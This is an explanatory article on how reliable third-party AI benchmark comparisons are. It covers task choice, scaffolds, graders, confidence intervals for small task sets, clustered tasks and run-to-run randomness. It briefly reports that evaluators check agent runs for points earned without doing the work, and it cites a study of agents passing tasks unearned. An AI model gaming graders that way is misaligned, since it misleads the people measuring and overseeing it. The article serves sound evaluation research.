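# How reliable are third-party comparisons of AI models? Task choice, scaffolds and small samples

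## What an evaluation score measures, and what "model A is better" claims

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks and reporting the share it solves as a score. The tasks may be exam questions or pieces of work that would take a person hours. A task set that many testers reuse is called a benchmark, and it lets them compare the scores of different models. Third-party evaluators are organisations that run such tests on models they did not build. One model may score higher than another because it is better, which is what readers tend to conclude, but the difference can also come from luck, from tasks that happen to suit one model, or from the software that the evaluator put around the models.

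### Who the evaluators are, and why their samples are small

Some third-party evaluators are research institutes, such as Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and collects the results on a public hub, and METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. An agent is a model that works over many steps, running commands and using tools. Artificial Analysis is a private firm, and a team at Princeton University runs a leaderboard for agents. Governments also test models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among the outside testers of OpenAI's models, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities.

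People rely on these bodies because a developer has an obvious interest in its own model's score. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outside reviewers have no clear conflict of interest, and that independent replication keeps developers from publishing only their best runs. Governments and the public can also base decisions on the results. Developers invite the testing too. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. Even so, according to Brundage (2026), AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts do.

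Tests are expensive, especially agent tests, in which the model may take dozens of steps on every task. Kapoor and colleagues, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, where a run is one attempt by one model at one task. That was less than $2 a run, but it paid for only one pass through each benchmark. Eight passes would cost roughly $320,000, as estimated in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass by a single model over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs on real software projects, costs several hundred dollars, and that a related benchmark with longer tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level of performance has become far cheaper to buy, but the overall cost of benchmarking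 has held steady or risen, which favours private firms with capital over academic groups.

Agent benchmarks therefore tend to have few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, has 20, and one evaluation costs about $9,500. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects studies in which researchers trimmed exam-style test suites, cutting the computation by a factor of 100 or more while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best.

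Evaluations also take staff time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need repair, and several people have to check runs in which the model may have earned points without doing the work. METR says it skips some releases entirely for lack of capacity.

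Before a release, time is often the tighter limit. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Charnock and colleagues note. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. (That list is an AI-assisted compilation with spot checks, so its exact figures deserve some caution.) It also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they had days where they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers, under a usage cap that ruled out large tests. Companies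 grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with them.

Some of this is changing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin work inside the company. They will work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the arrangement adds no tasks to public comparisons of capability. Once a model is on sale, evaluators mostly no longer face a deadline, but they still have to pay for runs.

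### The parts that produce a score

A table of results usually shows only each model and its score, which leaves out most of what went into the score. The list below follows Epoch AI's account of its own work. Several of its examples come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that is one of the simplest modern benchmarks.

| Part | What it is | How it can differ between two evaluations |
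|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version under test, with its reasoning setting | The same model can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort |
| Task set | The list of items that count towards the score | OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble |
| Prompt | The wording that puts the task to the model | Some GPQA-Diamond implementations ask for step-by-step thinking and others don't |
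| Sampling settings | Numbers that control how much chance enters the model's choice of words, chiefly the "temperature" | Default temperatures for GPQA-Diamond are 0, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the code library |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, manages its context and decides when it stops | An evaluator can use a minimal common scaffold or a commercial product such as Claude Code |
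| Machine | The computer environment in which an agent works | A faulty environment can make a task impossible, or leave the answer where the agent can find it |
| API provider | The company whose servers run the model and return its output | Some providers cut answers off early or return errors |
| Grader | Whatever decides if an attempt succeeded | It may be a text-matching rule, a suite of software tests or a second AI model |

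Every score depends on many such choices. "Model A scored 65%" is shorthand for "model A, with this prompt, in this scaffold, on this provider's servers, under this grader, scored 65%". The shorthand is often harmless. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, Epoch AI found that the scores developers report match those from independent runs, despite differences in wording and settings. More can go wrong with agent benchmarks because they have more parts, and Epoch AI ranks the scaffold as the most influential choice in setting one up.

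### Two things a score can estimate

Most evaluations score each task 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean of these scores is the pass rate, so 60 successes on 100 tasks give a mean of 0.6, or a pass rate of 60%. As a record of what happened, that figure has no margin of error. Uncertainty arises when someone uses it to estimate something beyond those results, and there are two different things it could estimate.

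One thing a score can estimate is the model's average result on this fixed list of tasks over endless repeat runs. Models answer partly at random, so another run on the same list might give 57 or 62. A company that wanted to hand over 100 recurring jobs, and no others, would want this average for those jobs.

The other target is the model's ability on the wider population of tasks that the list stands for. The 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, for example, are a sample of hard science questions, and almost everyone who looks at the score wants to know how well the model answers such questions in general. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that this general ability is the real object of interest, and treats a benchmark's questions as drawn from an unseen "question universe". A different draw would have contained somewhat easier or harder questions, or more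 of the kind that one model happens to be good at. The score therefore depends on chance in which questions were drawn as well as chance in the model's answers.

Repeat runs on the same tasks reduce only the randomness in the answers. In METR's tests of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the first two groups again would add very little information. To learn how the agent does on tasks of that length in general, an evaluator needs to test it on new ones.

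The standard error measures uncertainty as the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data of the same kind would give. If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, each time with a fresh sample, the scores would scatter around the true value, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those scores. Statistical theory gives a good estimate of it from a single sample if the sample is large enough. A fresh sample means new runs on the same tasks when the target is the fixed list, and new tasks as well when the target is the wider population. The same score can therefore have a small standard error for the first target and a much larger one for the second.

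A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, so a score of 60% with a standard error of 5 percentage points gives an interval from 50.2% to 69.8%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value, but any one of them might not. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the grader marks correct answers wrong, a larger sample will produce a narrower interval around a score that is too low.

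### What has to be true for A to be better than B

"A solved more of these tasks than B" is a report of an event. "A is better than B" goes further, and it rests on four premises:

1. The gap between the scores is larger than chance would plausibly produce.
2. The tasks represent the work in question.
3. The conditions were fair to both models.
4. The grading was right.

Chance alone can produce a sizable gap between scores. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, those differences were not statistically significant, so luck could easily explain them. Epoch AI saw similar variation even when it kept the implementation the same. If two different models scored 74% and 80% on that benchmark, the second would look clearly better.

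Whether tasks represent the work depends on which work the reader has in mind. METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR says they are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and background knowledge. A lead on such tasks is good evidence about similar tasks, and weaker evidence about a job. Evaluators can use tasks closer to real work, but then the sample tends to shrink. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that this evaluation took more work than most standard benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%,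 but with only 11 tasks, even a small difference between them would have been hard to interpret.

An evaluation can have both unfair conditions and grading errors, as happened on the Princeton leaderboard. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Princeton University's SAgE team reports on its *HAL* site that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in a scaffold that uses Claude Code than in the team's original one, especially after people corrected a few grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. The earlier result was low because of the scaffold and the grader, but a reader comparing it with another model's score could not have known that from the number alone.

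Grading errors can also inflate a model's score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a Princeton group's finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Such problems don't seem to be rare. In October 2026, after reviewing benchmarks, Epoch AI rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to decide on another four.

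All four premises have to hold, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Using ten thousand tasks would nearly settle whether the result was due to chance, but it would not fix a bad grader. Weaker claims require less support. For example, "A would probably beat B again on the same tasks in the same setup" can be true even if those tasks don't represent any others. Statistics can test the premise about chance, but testing the others requires experiments in which researchers change the tasks, the setup or the grading and see whether the ranking holds.

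### An example with 20 tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives two models, A and B, the same 20 tasks, with one run per task. Twenty is a small number but a realistic one, the size of PaperBench. Model A solves 13 tasks and model B solves 9, so a leaderboard would show 65% against 45%. Task by task, the results look like this:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 7 | 6 | 13 |
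| A fails | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Both models solve 7 of the tasks and neither solves 5. Only A solves 6, and only B solves 2.

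## How far a score can be off when there are few tasks

In the example with 20 tasks, each task is worth 5 percentage points, so model A's lead of 65% to 45% comes from four tasks. A different set of 20 similar tasks would probably have produced different scores. The likely error depends only on the pass rate and the number of tasks if the tasks are independent, but it can be several times larger if tasks share a source, such as a code repository or a text passage.

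### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a model has a true pass rate p on some kind of task, and an evaluator draws one such task at random. The result is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its mean is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). For n independent tasks the variances add up, so the number of tasks solved has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

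standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the measured score instead. This gives √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20), or 10.7 percentage points, for model A and 11.1 points for model B.

| Number of tasks | Standard error at a pass rate of 50% | Standard error at 90% | 95% margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 6.7 points | ±21.9 points |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.2 | ±13.9 |
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.6 | 2.1 | ±7.0 |
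| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.2 | 1.3 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | ±3.1 |

The error is largest when the score is 50% and shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A benchmark like PaperBench, with 20 tasks at about $9,500 per evaluation, would need 80 tasks at about $38,000 per evaluation, not counting the work of writing 60 more tasks.

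With one run per task, the formula gives the uncertainty about the wider population of tasks but overstates the uncertainty about the fixed list. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed a framework around this distinction for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *New Report*, NIST's summary of their work, uses GPQA-Diamond as an example. The simple standard error gives valid intervals for questions of that kind in general, but needlessly wide ones for the benchmark's own questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general.

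These errors are large enough to rank the weaker of two models first. If two models have true pass rates of 60% and 55% and their results are independent, the weaker one solves more tasks in about 32% of 20-task evaluations. They tie in another 12%, so the better model finishes ahead in only 56%. The weaker model still finishes ahead 27% of the time on 50 tasks, 14% on 198, 5% on 500 and 1% on 1,000. Such reversals are rarer when both models face the same tasks, because they usually fail many of the same ones, and a paired comparison takes this overlap into account.

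Even large benchmarks give small samples when you split their scores by category. FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, has around 300 problems in 23 categories. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that some of those categories contain fewer than three problems.

### Why the usual interval fails on small task sets

The usual 95% interval, called the normal approximation or Wald interval, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in that title), under which the average of many independent results closely follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. With few tasks, the approximation can be poor.

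The interval is sometimes obviously wrong. If a model solves all 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would imply complete certainty after 20 tasks. If the model solves 19, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, even though a score can't exceed 100%.

The more serious and less visible problem is the interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. A model with a true pass rate of 98% solves all 20 tasks in about 67% of evaluations. Each time, the interval is the single point 100%, which misses the true value. An interval labeled 95% therefore has a coverage of about 33% here.

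The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, fixes this. The normal approximation computes one standard error from the measured score and uses it in both directions. Wilson's method computes a standard error for each possible true pass rate and keeps the rates for which the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors. For model A's 65%, the lowest such rate is 43.3%, where the standard error is 11.1 points, and the highest is 81.9%, where it is 8.6 points. The interval extends further below 65% than above it because the standard error shrinks near the top of the scale.

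Nobody has to search through the rates one by one, since the condition is a quadratic equation with a simple solution. For k successes on n tasks, with p̂ = k/n, the 95% interval is:

(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + 0.96 ) / (n + 3.84)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) interprets the first term, the midpoint, as what the score would be after adding about four imaginary tasks, half solved and half failed. This pulls the interval towards 50%, strongly for a small task set and hardly at all for a large one.

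Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k successes and n − k failures, the probability distribution for the pass rate is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For model A, this is Beta(14, 8). The interval is the middle 95% of the distribution. It is easier to interpret than a confidence interval because, if one accepts the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

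| Result on 20 tasks | Normal approximation | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 solved (model B) | 23.2% to 66.8% | 25.8% to 65.8% | 25.7% to 66.0% |
| 13 solved (model A) | 44.1% to 85.9% | 43.3% to 81.9% | 43.0% to 81.9% |
| 19 solved | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 solved | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The Wilson and Beta intervals nearly coincide. In the middle of the scale, the normal approximation is close to them, and all three methods give models A and B ranges that overlap by more than 20 points. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the gap between two models is real; that requires a test of the difference. At 19 or 20 solved, the choice of method changes the conclusion. A reader of the first column would think that a model with 20 out of 20 almost never fails, but a model that fails one task in seven could also occasionally get that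 score.

The same problem occurs near 0%, where evaluators look for rare events. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) studies how often agents pass tasks without earning it, and uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero. One of its task sets is Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks. If an evaluator found no unearned passes on 89 tasks, the normal approximation would give an interval of 0% to 0%, and Wilson's method would give 0% to 4.1%.

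### How often the intervals miss

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates at random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each one, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), or 80,000 in total. They then computed intervals by each method and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true pass rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds, and coverage barely changed.

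On 100 tasks, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and their coverage was worse with fewer tasks. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, did no better. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the intended coverage at every sample size. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary.

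They then examined real results from a benchmark by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. In its 20 questions, a model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. The models tested were versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. All are long obsolete, but the statistical problem doesn't depend on the model. Some of the normal-approximation intervals extended beyond the range of possible scores, and others had zero width. The same happened with 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

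In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran newer simulations on synthetic data and on small random subsets of real benchmark results. For the real data, Arawjo treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true score.

| Number of tasks | Normal approximation, synthetic data | Normal approximation, real results | Wilson, synthetic data | Wilson, real results |
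|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The synthetic figures are so low partly because Arawjo deliberately included extreme pass rates, such as 2% and 98%. The real results are probably a better guide to ordinary benchmarks. In those, the normal approximation's intervals were fine at 100 tasks but clearly too narrow at 15 or 30. Wilson's interval worked in every case. Arawjo also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 tasks, and the paper's accompanying software reports no statistics below 15. Epoch AI compared six models on 11 office tasks, which is below that minimum.

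Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard method is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they say the better methods are just as easy to apply, perform no worse on large task sets and perform much better on small ones. An evaluator also can't easily know in advance how many tasks are enough, since it depends on the situation. Bowyer and colleagues chose the vague phrase "a few hundred" for their title to avoid suggesting a fixed threshold.

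This seems right, although the correction to the normal-approximation interval is minor for scores between roughly 30% and 70%. It matters most for benchmarks that models have nearly solved and for events that almost never happen. One could also object that the Beta interval depends on its starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by simulating models whose true rates clustered in one region, for instance around 83%. The Beta intervals were too wide on small task sets, but the problem shrank quickly as tasks were added.

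Reporting no interval at all is a more common fault than reporting the wrong one. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 published benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### Tasks that share a source

All the calculations above require tasks to be independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 repair tasks from 12 software projects. A model that misunderstands the passage or doesn't know the project will tend to fail several tasks together, so each further task from the same source adds less information than a task from a new source.

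Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's argument about an unseen universe of questions, recommends clustered standard errors for this case. The method comes from the social sciences. For each task, take its score minus the overall average, and call this the deviation. Add up the deviations within each cluster, square each cluster's total, and add the squares:

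clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)² )

If results within clusters are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel, and the formula gives about the same standard error as before. If a model tends to pass or fail whole clusters, the deviations within each cluster add up and the standard error grows.

Suppose the 20 tasks in the running example came from five code repositories with four tasks each, and model A solved 4, 4, 3, 2 and 0 of them, still 13 out of 20. The mean is 2.6 successes per repository, so the deviations from it are 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −2.6. Their squares sum to 11.2, and the clustered standard error is √11.2 / 20, or 16.7 points instead of 10.7.

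A second formula shows where the increase comes from. Let m be the number of tasks in each cluster, and let ρ (rho) be the intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly results within a cluster agree. At ρ = 0 they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. Each task has m − 1 neighbours in its cluster, and each neighbour adds ρ times the variance of a single task. The variance of the score is therefore larger than for independent tasks by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

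design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. In the example with five repositories, the design effect is (16.7 / 10.7)², or about 2.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.49. The 20 tasks are therefore as informative as about eight independent ones.

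Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage. MGSM has 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
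| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

When tasks share passages, the number of tasks is a poor guide to how precise a score is. DROP has almost three times as many tasks as RACE-H, but its score is much less precise. Sharing passages has little effect on precision in RACE-H, so evaluators have to measure the effect rather than assume it is large. Miller concludes that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models probably gave intervals that were too narrow for its reading tests, and suggests that evaluators publish the number of clusters next to the number of tasks.

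Smaller studies can be affected more. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) examines how models reason in strategic games, using many repeat trials that share a game, a prompt and a history. Accounting for this overlap widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1 for individual models, and by 7.6 for all models pooled.

The extreme case is a study with only one task. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares how chatbots respond to a single written scenario, with 30 responses for each model and condition. If a behaviour never appears in 30 responses, the Wilson interval is 0% to 11.4%. The paper warns that these intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios. Another thousand responses to the same scenario would narrow the interval but still wouldn't show how the chatbots respond to different ones.

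### The same number of problems from fewer sources

An evaluator who can run 100 tasks still has to decide how many sources to take them from. Qiu's November study, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), tested how much this choice matters. The first benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, where the sources are templates for school maths problems and each template produces many variants. Qiu used 250 templates with 20 variants each and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer every problem 64 times. Qiu then used these answers to simulate many evaluations of 100 problems, with 16 attempts per problem and a fixed mix of difficulty levels, changing only the number of templates.

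| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.24 | 51% |

The standard deviation here is the real standard error, measured over 1,000 simulated evaluations for each row. It more than tripled from the first row to the last, though the model and the number of problems stayed the same. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula uses only the score and the number of tasks. With ten templates, a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. Qiu notes that differences of 10 points or more between two candidates can be noise in such a test.

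Variants of one template were very similar in difficulty for the model. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success (the typical estimate of ρ was 0.74). With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so the 100 problems provide as much information as about 13 independent ones. With a fixed number of templates, going from five to ten problems per template doubles the work but lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

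The textbook formula underestimated the increase: it gave a factor of 2.77, the square root of the design effect, while Qiu measured 3.52 on templates held back for the check. The difference arose because the comparison test, which had 100 templates, used a large share of those available, including 30 of the 40 at the hardest level. One draw therefore closely resembled the next, and the scores varied unusually little. When Qiu added the standard correction for sampling from a limited pool, the prediction rose to 3.49. The uncorrected factor of about 2.8 is right for an interval about a much larger pool of templates.

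For a second test, Qiu simulated 40-task evaluations using public task-by-task results from 129 earlier agent submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Tasks from the same repository were much less alike than tasks from the same maths template, with a median ρ of only 0.034. Even so, drawing the 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly better than a random draw, because it covered nearly all the repositories large enough to use.

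Choosing repositories first also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because small repositories then counted as much as large ones. Much of the clustering reflected task difficulty. The median ρ fell to 0.012 once Qiu adjusted for how hard each task was for the other agents.

Even a ρ of 0.034 matters, because the design effect multiplies it by the size of the cluster. The full benchmark averages 42 tasks per repository. For a claim about software projects in general, that gives a design effect of about 2.4, so the 500 tasks are worth around 210 independent ones. The effective number is probably lower still, because the repositories differ greatly in size and the largest ones contain most of the tasks. A claim about only these 12 projects doesn't need the correction, because the projects are not a sample of a larger group there.

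### When there are too few clusters to measure the error

Clustered standard errors estimate how much sources differ by comparing the sources in the test, so having few sources leaves little to compare. The cluster bootstrap has the same weakness. Thousands of times, it draws whole clusters at random from those in the evaluation, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score to see how much it varies. With 40 tasks from a single repository, every draw returns the same 40 tasks and the same score. The interval therefore has no width, and in Qiu's test its coverage was 0%. The clustered formula also gives zero here, because the tasks' deviations from the average score sum to zero over the whole set.

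With two repositories, the bootstrap can only draw the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each, so on average it captures half the true variance between repositories. Its confidence intervals contained the true value 53% of the time with two repositories, 82% with four and 91% with eight. On the maths problems, they did so 85% of the time with ten templates and 93% with 20.

Anglin found a related problem in simulations of text classification, where one person often writes several of the texts. Dividing the sample size by the design effect was not enough to make the intervals accurate. The multiplier of 1.96 also had to be larger, because a standard error estimated from a few clusters is itself uncertain. The usual replacement is 2.26 with ten clusters, 2.78 with five, and 12.7 with two. For the five hypothetical repositories above, the larger multiplier would widen model A's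 interval to run from about 19% to above 100%.

More elaborate statistics help only to a limited extent. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both simple and clustered standard errors gave poor coverage on small sets of grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups explicitly came close to the intended coverage. The simulated data matched that model's assumptions about how groups differ, but the model also held up reasonably well when the researchers changed the distribution of true pass rates.

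Qiu proposes taking ρ from outside the evaluation, either from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a pilot study with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The evaluator then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage on the concentrated tests to between 93% and 98% for the maths problems, and to 94% or 95% for SWE-bench. For planning, ten earlier SWE-bench submissions were enough to predict, within 3%, how much the typical new submission's standard deviation would grow on tests with two or more repositories, and three did nearly as well.

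The remedy worked for the plain pass rate, but for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage with ten templates reached only 76%. The evaluator also has to pick the right groups. When Qiu grouped the competition problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, ρ was 0.40, which looked like strong clustering but arose because each simulated test had a different mix of subjects and levels. When Qiu fixed the mix, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage without any correction.

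ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. Across the SWE-bench submissions, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the standard error is 6% larger than the simple formula gives at the low end of that range and 54% larger at the high end. An evaluator can plan with the typical value, but should re-estimate ρ from the new model's results.

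## Why the same model scores differently when it is run again

Scores vary even when the tasks and settings stay the same, because of the way models choose words and the servers that run them. In agents, a small early difference can lead to a different approach to the whole task.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number z for every token it knows. The software turns these numbers into probabilities, which depend on the temperature T, and draws a token at random:

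probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, "search" has a probability of 60% and "check" has 40%. At 0.5, "search" rises to 69%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. At 0, the software takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

The same model can give different output when it is run again, partly because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum. Commercial servers process requests from many users in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that changing the batch size can change how the software adds the numbers. The token probabilities for one request therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes research by the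 AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the token probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the single letter "x" kept fluctuating over two weeks. Differences in hardware and between API providers add further variation.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found these rounding effects negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 0, a tiny change is enough to alter which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

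One changed word often does no harm in a short answer, but it can change an agent's result because the agent reads its own earlier output at every later step. In one case from the study described next, the model Qwen3-32B had to make part of Django, a web framework, work with Python's standard loops. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run guessed which file to look in, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

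### Ten runs of the same agents

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks to measure how much such differences change a score. They tested three open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents) and Devstral-2 (a larger coding model). They ran each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features, and at two temperatures, 0 and the model's recommended setting (between 0.2 and 1.0). They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks.

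The table gives the mean score over ten runs, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
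| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, two runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time, and by 3 points or more about 16%. Many papers claim improvements of this size after running each agent once. Chance can't explain the large gaps in the table, though, such as the one between Devstral-2's scores in the two scaffolds.

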